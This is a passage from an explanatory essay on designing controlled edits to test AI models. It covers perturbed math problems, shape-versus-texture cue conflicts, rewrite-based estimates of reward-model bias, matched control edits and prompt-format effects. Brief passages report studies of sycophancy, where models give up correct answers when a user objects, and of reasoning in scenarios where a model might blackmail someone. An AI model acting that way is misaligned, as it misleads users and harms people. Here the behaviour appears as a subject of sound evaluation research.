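Software engineers routinely test a program by changing its input in ways that have a known effect. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this practice to language models with a method and software tool called CheckList. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises its three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples of one behaviour, such as recognising that "not good" is negative.
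- An **invariance test** makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city's name with another in a hotel review.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. Adding "the room was filthy" to the review should not make the model rate it as more positive.

Directional tests are useful when nobody knows the exact right answer. People may disagree about whether a review deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7 and still agree on which way an added complaint should move it. But a model that only reacts to a word in the complaint, such as "filthy", would pass, and so would one whose score moved far too much or too little.

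In one user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, the team behind a commercial sentiment analysis model used CheckList to find new bugs, although they had already tested the model extensively.

Newer models do better on invariance tests, at least in mathematics. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded high-school problems without changing their content and tested 34 models. Accuracy fell by 9–11% for the smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were fairly stable. However, a model that ignored changes it should have noticed would also be stable on this test.

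Some researchers therefore add an edit that does change the right answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes six kinds of edit that leave a problem's answer unchanged, including typos, new names and distracting text. A seventh adds a contradictory premise, so the model should report that the problem has no solution. The analysis starts with problems that a model always solves. It labels the model "robust" on a problem if its accuracy never falls by more than 10 percentage points under any of the seven edits, and "spurious" if the largest fall is 25 points or more.

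This rule gives the same label to two opposite failures, a lack of invariance when a model makes mistakes because of typos and a lack of sensitivity when it "solves" an impossible problem. The rule also makes random variation look like fragility. The chosen problems started with perfect scores, so a second run with the same wording could only score the same or lower, and taking the worst of seven results makes the apparent drop larger.

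### Keeping or breaking the method

A model may also use a solution method it has learned without checking that the method still applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) tests for this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, each edited in two ways. The original method still works after the "simple" edit but not after the "hard" edit, even though the hard edit keeps the wording close to the original. Both edits change the final answer, so a model can't score by reciting the old one. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds made the edits, and a second annotator checked each answer.

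In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

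Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the 10 wrong attempts, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. A specific wrong answer, like this one or Hans's 20 taps, is more informative than a low score. But someone who had never seen the original problem could also answer 1/12 by overlooking the order of the presenters.

Huang and colleagues report separate scores for the 115 problems from MATH's test set. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, tested newer models on the same 115, so the results can be roughly compared. The first three rows come from the 2025 study and the last four from the 2026 one.

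| Model | Original | Simple edit (method still works) | Hard edit (method fails) | Gap between edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 63.5% | 41.7% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 14.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 18.0 |
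| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% | 24.0 |

With 115 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the order of the models means little. But the gap appears in every row. The newer models are all small and open, so their results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026.

The simple edit is the control. It shows how much accuracy falls when a problem is merely new, and for these models it hardly falls at all. The simple edit also exposed some memorised problems. MetaMath-13B, an older model, scored 32% on originals from MATH's training set but only 7% on their simple edits. On problems from the test set, it scored 5% on the originals and 8% on the simple edits.

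The control doesn't match the hard edits for difficulty, though. Huang and colleagues told their annotators to write hard versions that needed deeper understanding and harder skills, and they say the resulting set is more difficult. We should expect any solver to do worse on it, even one that always chose the right method. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, and scores fell by an average of 21.73% in relative terms. Even GPT-5 did worse. A fairer control would be a third set of edits that keep the method but make the problems as difficult as the hard versions, for instance by requiring longer calculations.

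Huang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by reading wrong solutions to problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They estimated that misapplied memory caused 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight of 20) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five of 20). These estimates are very rough because the samples are so small.

They also showed the models the original problem with its solution before asking the edited one. This helped nearly all the models on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5% overall. The example probably misled the models on some problems, but an unknown share of these reversals must be due to chance, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet could get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

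To test whether models were misapplying the old method, Song and colleagues labelled each step of the models' written reasoning, using eleven categories such as working backwards or trying special cases. If models reused the old method, the mixture of steps should have changed no more after a hard edit than after a simple one. The mixture changed more after hard edits in all six models tested. For Qwen3-8B, the average distance from the original mixture (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.043 after simple edits and 0.066 after hard ones.

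This makes it unlikely that wholesale reuse explains the drop, though Song and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out reuse of a particular wrong step. The labels are also broad, and another AI model assigned them. A model that kept the old method but checked its work more often because the numbers came out oddly would also show a different mixture of labels.

### Shape against texture

An experiment on images made cue conflicts popular in AI research. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People recognised silhouettes and outlines of objects much better than the networks did, which suggested that the networks needed texture. But the networks had trained only on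 photographs, so they might have failed because these images were unfamiliar, much as the degus may have avoided the useless rakes because they were new.

To get round this, the researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another. They made 1,280 images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

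When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object, its shape score rose to 81%. As a surface-only baseline, they also tested networks limited to small patches of an image. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. A network can therefore score well on ordinary ImageNet without recognising whole shapes.

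An image of a cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, so these images show only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how well it recognises either one alone. A network might identify shapes almost perfectly and still classify by texture whenever both are present. Similarly, the crows preferred the hook to the curve but relied on the curve when there was no hook.

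The usual shape-bias score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first model recognises almost nothing. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, with no improvement on shapes.

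Kim and colleagues found problems with the pictures too. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all their labels, only 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. Restricting the choice to a short list raised these figures to 20% and 30%, partly by turning other answers into apparent matches. People agreed much less about the textures (an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect) than about the shapes (0.73). They may therefore have preferred shape partly because the textures were hard to identify.

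Their alternative uses clearer images and scores each cue separately, by how high the model ranks the correct label among all the labels. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on. This measures sensitivity to each cue rather than preference between them.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion more directly. In the conflict images, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and it included colours and bits of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

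Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting cues against each other. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or into a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserved edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

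| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A network that relied mainly on texture should have done badly in the third column, but ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy there. It lost most of its accuracy when the shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely mostly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

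But the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measurements, the fine shuffling left only about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing left about 52% of the texture. This imbalance could explain some of the difference between 28% and 80%. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which might cause a network to make errors.

Both results can be correct, because ResNet-50 may follow texture when it contradicts shape and still perform reasonably well when texture is reduced. But the first result no longer seems enough to justify the claim that such networks depend mainly on texture for ordinary photographs. The pattern also does not hold for every kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite pictures, reducing texture substantially harmed performance, which makes sense if texture distinguishes a field from a residential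 area.

### Changes of different sizes

Researchers can test several levels of a feature instead of two to check whether the response depends on the size of the change. Suppose a tool fails on 10%, 50% or 90% of trial runs. An agent that tracks reliability should give a different estimate for each rate, while an agent that only notices that the tool sometimes fails might give the same low estimate each time.

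The correct curve sometimes has a sharp step. If a job needs a tool that succeeds at least 80% of the time, the agent's choice should switch abruptly at 80%, even though its estimate of reliability should change gradually. The curve should be flat when only surface features change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies increasingly strong edits to the 100 school arithmetic problems used in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. The edits preserve the meaning, so any slope is a sign of fragility.

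Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, combined a graded design with a crossed one. They gave models that handle both text and images a question, a passage supporting one answer and a picture supporting another. They blurred the picture at six levels and replaced 0% to 100% of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels. Crossing the two gave 36 versions of each of 2,765 examples.

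Blurring the picture moved the four tested models towards the passage's answer, and scrambling the passage moved them towards the picture's. The average shift was mostly gradual, but a model could produce this either by blending the two sources or by always following the more convincing one and switching at different points on different examples.

To separate these explanations, Barua and colleagues measured each model's preference between the two answers with only the passage, with only the picture, and with neither. They expressed preferences as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, with positive values favouring the passage. Their model of blending is:

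s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here π₀ is the preference with no evidence, e_T is the shift that the passage causes alone, and e_V is the shift that the picture causes alone. The two weights β show how much each shift counts when both sources are present.

They estimated the weights from the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the 25 conditions in which both were degraded. The predictions explained 80–86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that followed only the more convincing source explained 45–61%. An interaction term, which would let the influence of the passage depend on the strength of the picture, barely improved the predictions. So these models behave more like model C than model D on the log-odds scale.

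The formula also shows whether a model follows the text because the passage contains stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight. Suppose the passage alone shifts the log-odds by 4 and the picture alone by −2, while the weights are 0.5 for the passage and 0.8 for the picture. The total is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the model follows the passage even though it gives the picture more weight. An ordinary cue-conflict test would record this as a bias towards text. Barua and colleagues argue that stronger evidence in the passages largely explains the "blind faith in text" that earlier researchers had reported.

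For quantities such as lengths, there is a standard for how much weight each source deserves. If the two sources have independent errors with variances σ_I² for the image and σ_T² for the text, the most accurate combination gives the image a weight of

w = (1/σ_I²) / (1/σ_I² + 1/σ_T²)

When the image's typical error is twice the text's, the weight on the image, w, is 0.2. If the image then indicates 0.60 and the text 0.50, the best answer is 0.52. Small disagreements are useful here because researchers can calculate the weight from an answer that falls between the two values.

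*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which the two sources disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers calculated each model's ideal weights from its errors when it had only one source. The models' average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler in the image also fell furthest below their ideal weights, so they discounted the image even more than its unreliability justified. In 39% of the conflict trials, however, the image's value lay outside the interval given in the text, so the two sources contradicted each other outright. A sensible observer might then disregard one source instead of averaging the two.

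## Making the edited items and checking that only one thing changed

An edit to a text or a program often changes something besides the feature that researchers meant to vary. Such an *off-target change* adds a new confound. Different ways of making the edits tend to cause different kinds of off-target change.

### Four ways to make an edit

A template, a fixed text with slots to fill in, works well when every condition uses the same one and only the slot's content changes. But some tests need a different template for each condition, and those templates may differ in several ways. SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give up its answer when the user objects), has this problem. Its developers reported that objections made before the model's answer were more effective than objections made after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed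 that the milder early objections also named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones did not.

The new comparison adds the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. In the original comparison, where only the early objections named an answer, the small model Qwen2.5-3B adopted the user's answer 31.4 percentage points more often after early objections than after late ones. Naming an answer contributed +45.7 points to this difference and timing contributed −14.3, so when both kinds of objection named an answer, the model adopted it less often after the early ones. The timing effect was negative in three of the five combinations of model and task. The new comparison still isn't fully matched, because in the multiple-choice version the late objection includes "I think you are wrong", while the early one asks why the named answer is correct.

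Researchers can catch some of these faults by reading their templates side by side. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how AI judges respond to reworded instructions, checks that both wordings in a pair call for the same set of answers, that neither reverses the question, and that both name the right property. It still has to assume that a competent reader would take the two wordings as the same question.

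People who edit by hand can take account of what each item means, but their edits may not fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports experiments on models' written reasoning in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had almost no effect on the outcome. They often seemed out of place, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model generated from the same point had larger effects. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences could have wrongly concluded that the sentences' content hardly mattered.

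A hand edit can also leave an item with more than one right answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) simplified classic puzzles by changing or removing premises, and some of the new versions had several plausible answers. The paper added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution", which solved that problem but made a second change to the item.

For code, researchers can write rules that transform a program automatically, such as turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 transformations from four earlier publications and applied them to C and C++ functions. Each transformation was supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but after checking up to 20 results for each by hand, they rejected 23 of the 39. One rule moved the declaration of a loop variable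 inside the first loop, which left a second loop referring to a variable that no longer existed there. A single fault was enough to reject a transformation, so the share of faulty edits may have been much lower. Some of the rules may also have worked better on the code their developers had in mind.

One safeguard is to run the transformed programs. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) first tries each new transformation on programming-contest solutions and compares the outputs. But contest programs are self-contained, so a transformation that passes this test can still fail on messier code.

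Language models can rewrite thousands of texts cheaply, but they also tend to tidy them up. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had asked it to change. Suppose researchers ask it to make a negative film review full of typos positive and change nothing else. If another model scores the new version higher, the rise could be due to the sentiment or the spelling. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an earlier method, in which researchers list other features for the rewriter to hold fixed. This helps only with features they think to list, and the rewriter may still change them.

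### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), accepts that rewrites are imperfect and tries to cancel the errors. They developed it for *reward models*, which score the responses of other AI models and so help to train them. Let R(x, y) be the score for response y to prompt x, and let W be 1 if the response has the attribute of interest, such as positive sentiment, and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to estimate is the *average treatment effect*:

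ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response that differ only in the attribute, and E is the average over prompts and responses. This is an average differential response. It is difficult to measure because a dataset contains only one of the two versions of each response.

The simplest way to estimate an attribute's effect on a score is to label the responses and subtract the average score of those without the attribute from the average of those with it. If negative reviews also have more typos, for example, the difference includes the effect of the typos, however large the dataset. Comparing each original with one rewrite keeps the topic the same, but the rewrite is also tidier than the original.

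RATE instead compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. The second rewrite restores the original value of the attribute but usually leaves the typos corrected. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the attribute set to w, the difference for one response is:

- if the original has the attribute: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0));
- if it does not: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

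The estimate is the average of these differences over all responses. Averaging over only one of the two groups gives the effect for that group, which may differ from the overall effect.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of their reviews received these scores:

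| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 (typos in the original) | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Review 2 (no added typos) | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. With single rewrites, the differences are −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, which average −1.0. With double rewrites, they are −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which average −0.05, close to the expected zero. The rewriter also changed the second reviewer's girlfriend to an ex-girlfriend, and the next rewrite kept that change, so it should largely cancel as well.

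The cancellation depends on two assumptions:

1. The off-target features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute.
2. The score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never alters, and another that depends on the features it may alter.

Under these assumptions, the second part has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses.

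The same reasoning shows when a single rewrite is misleading. If tidying adds e points to the score, the single-rewrite estimate is e points too low for responses that originally had the attribute and e points too high for the others. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy. In the vowel experiment, all the added typos were in one group, so the errors did not cancel. As the number of typos increased, the labelled-group and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

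In a second experiment, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be close to zero. They selected a little over 9,000 reviews in different mixtures. At one extreme, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. At the other, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The labelled-group estimate depended heavily on the mixture. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and RATE's stayed near zero. A third experiment used 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset to estimate the effect of helpfulness on a reward model. Nobody knew the true effect, but it shouldn't have depended on how often the helpful responses were also complex. The labelled-group estimate rose with this overlap, while RATE's stayed almost constant.

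Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The labelled-group method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent "length bias" of reward models may come from the evaluation data. Because the true effects are unknown here, this comparison shows only that the choice of method matters. The evidence for RATE comes from the artificial experiments.

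The first assumption is also doubtful for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In its example of lengthening, the rewrite of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise adds new content, including advice to do at least 30 minutes a day. If lengthening adds details and shortening removes them, the second rewrite reverses the off-target change instead of repeating it, and the difference in detail remains in the estimate.

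Rewriters may also be better at adding an attribute than removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), one AI judge rated the quality of ordinary rewrites at an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. These scores don't show what went wrong, but they make it less likely that rewriters err equally in both directions. A more guided rewriting method reduced the gap, with scores of 9.60 and 9.32.

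The first assumption also fails if each rewrite polishes the text further. Suppose every rewrite adds 0.5 points. RATE's estimate is then 0.5 too high for responses that started with the attribute, because the version with the attribute has been rewritten twice and the version without it only once. For the other responses this is reversed, and the estimate is 0.5 too low. The errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size.

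The second assumption fails if the attribute interacts with an off-target feature. Suppose typos lower the score of a positive review by two points but don't affect the score of a negative one. Both rewrites are free of typos, so RATE measures the effect of sentiment in clean text, which is two points higher than in text with typos. This may be useful, but it is not the average effect for the original reviews.

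Some texts have no sensible value for the attribute being edited. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and admit that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

### Check the property and the correct answer

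RATE corrects an average, but it can't fix an item whose answer key is wrong. Before running a test, researchers should therefore confirm that each functional edit changed the target property and that each surface edit left it unchanged. For text, this means asking people or another model to judge.

Without this check, bad edits can make a model look insensitive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of responses, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. A good judge should reverse its verdict every time, but this one did so in only 37.7% of pairs. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that faulty ones may have contributed to the low rate. If people verified the pairs and the rate rose sharply when recalculated using only the sound ones, that would mean much of the apparent insensitivity came from the edits.

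Researchers should not use the model under test to check the edits. A common measure of whether edits worked, used in *iFlip* (2026), is the share that change the prediction of the model being explained. That suits the purpose of finding out what changes a model's predictions. But if researchers kept only those edits for a test of sensitivity, the model would respond to 100% of them because they were selected for that response.

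Other AI models are imperfect substitutes for human judges. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, asked five language models to edit texts so that the correct label changed, and had 90 people label samples of the results. For film reviews, people judged that only 42% to 73% of the edits changed the label, depending on the editing model and method. If the true figure were 42%, a model that labelled every review correctly would change its answer on only 42% of the pairs.

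AI judges mostly overestimated success on the film reviews and underestimated it on news topics and on logical relations between sentences. (The paper describes its subtraction in the opposite order, but that would imply success rates above 100%.) The judges that most often agreed with people came from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The people did not always agree with each other (their agreement score was 0.55), and each sample had only 45 edits.

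Whoever judges the items should not know the hypothesis or the intended answer, for much the same reason that Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the number. If judges who know either approve edits that blind judges reject, their expectations have probably influenced them.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply a version of this rule to edits made by an AI agent. A second model, which doesn't see how the edit affected the responses, describes what changed and flags any edit that altered several things. This removes about 10% of the edits. Another agent then makes each edit again from the description alone, and about 90% of the results recur. An effect that doesn't recur may have depended on incidental wording in the original edit.

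In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum", whose parameters were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so renaming alone can't explain the change.

### Match the length and add control edits

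A *control edit* changes about as much of an item as the functional edit but should not affect the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why tests need one. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions. Without this comparison, the first result might look like gender bias.

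Larger edits also have larger effects. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 5%, the rate of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. The researchers therefore measure the share of tokens that the edit of interest changes and ask a language model for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point where possible.

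They used these controls to repeat an earlier study, which had concluded that language models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two Llama models. Only five tests showed an effect significantly larger than the control's, and all five were of edits that made the language more colourful, on the smaller model.

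Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the original prompt, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than a paraphrase caused. Unedited re-runs alone would therefore not have been a sufficient control. An effect that is clear against unedited re-runs but disappears against matched control edits probably reflects a general sensitivity to rewording.

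Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real effect. When they asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, far more than paraphrasing did. Their negative results still don't show that gender has no effect. The repeated study used only 100 patient descriptions, and paraphrasing a medical description may change its meaning, which would make the control too strict.

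Counting changed answers can also miss a consistent shift in one direction. A paraphrase and a gender swap might change a similar number of answers, even if the paraphrase pushes them both ways equally and the gender swap pushes them mostly one way. In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

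Edits that add text need a control for length. Gupta and colleagues compared an instruction to answer concisely with a filler sentence of almost the same length, in which the user mentions looking at the question again that evening. If the filler had the same effect as the instruction, the extra words alone could explain it. Adding an irrelevant clause to an arithmetic problem needs the same kind of control. Edit size also matters in code, where a functional edit may change one character while renaming a variable changes dozens.

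### Balance order and position

Models may favour whichever option comes first, so researchers should *counterbalance* the items by showing each pair in both orders. If a model prefers one option by d and coming first adds b, the two orders give d + b and d − b, which average to d. Researchers who haven't counterbalanced can run the items again in the reverse order. If the model then prefers the other option, position was responsible for much of the original preference.

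The position of an instruction matters too. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 multiple-choice items, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in to the user 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, though the wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions. When the wording was identical and the questions were open-ended, the move made Llama-3.1-8B give in 5.1 points less often and had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. A correction calculated for one model may therefore be wrong for another, and a ranking of models can depend on where the tester puts the instruction. All of these models are small, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current leading models.

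Reversing a rating scale can also change how often a model refuses to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on subjective qualities such as the intelligence of the people who live there. When the study identified places by coordinates and reversed the scale so that 0 meant the most intelligent, refusals rose from 10% to 61%. Averaging the ratings from the two versions would have mixed very different sets of answers. Researchers who reverse a scale should therefore compare refusal rates first, then compare ratings only for items the model answered in both versions.

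### Write new items

A model may know the answer to a published item without working it out. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared well-known riddles with new questions that resemble riddles but have literal answers. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the new questions. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that remembered more riddles also answered more of them correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88), although more capable models might be better at both.

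Edits that change the answer, like those in *MATH-Perturb*, stop a model from scoring by recalling the original answer, but its memory of the original solution can still interfere. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles in this way. Such items are a kind of cue conflict between the problem and a remembered solution. A low score may mean that the model can't solve the altered problem, or that it could have solved it if the wording had been unfamiliar.

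*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made famous puzzles trivially easy, and models often still gave the original solution. It then put the easy problems into new settings with different wording, and every model did better. The failures were therefore at least partly due to memory of the familiar text.

To measure whether a model can solve a kind of problem, researchers should write new items with unfamiliar wording, match them to the published ones for difficulty, and keep them private until after the test. If the model scores much higher on the published items than on the new ones, memorisation has probably inflated the original result, especially if the model can complete the published items from their opening words.

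## Asking the question: how the prompt and the scoring affect the result

In one test story, Jill has just moved into a new house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on stories like this. GPT-4 did much worse than people, but it hardly ever claimed that the speaker knew. It usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every answer right.

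The original wording had the opposite effect on Llama 2, an otherwise weaker model. Its largest version beat the human participants, with perfect scores in all but one run. But the correct answer to the key question was always "no", so a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would also get a perfect score. After varying how likely it was that the speaker knew, Strachan and colleagues concluded that Llama's superiority was illusory and possibly due to a bias towards that answer.

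Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the ability a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a particular test. An *auxiliary task demand* is anything a test requires besides the ability it targets, such as interpreting the question or answering in a set format. For example, babies of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can say the names, so a test that required speech would fail to detect what they know.

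Three kinds of control can help to separate a missing ability from an extra demand:

| Control | Expected result if the ability is missing | Expected result if the extra demand is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the same items | People do well | People also do badly |
| Test the extra skill alone | The model does well | The model does badly |
| Remove the demand with a hint or a tool | The model still fails | The model succeeds |

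None of these is conclusive alone. For example, people and models can fail the same item for different reasons, and a hint can give away the answer.

### Do demands hurt weaker models more?

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on four tasks, each in a more demanding and a less demanding form. Two were reasoning tasks, one using number patterns and the other trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3 but costs $1.50. In both reasoning tasks, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right option a higher probability than the alternatives. In the two language tasks, the researchers either asked the model about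 a text or measured the probabilities it gave to words and sentences.

The less demanding form generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This interaction between model size and method was statistically significant for number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. The researchers also tested ten training snapshots of one model, OLMo 7B, on number patterns and word prediction, and in both tasks the less demanding form gave good results earlier in training.

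Guessing can distort the comparison between writing and choosing, though. A model that guesses will get half of all two-option questions right but will almost never write the right answer by luck, so weak models would show a large gap even if they had no hidden ability. On the trick questions, for example, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to either. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so a forced choice between the correct and tempting answers could make the small models look more careful. The grammar task avoids this problem, since guessing scores 50% in both forms, but its interaction was only just significant.

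### Ways of recording a response

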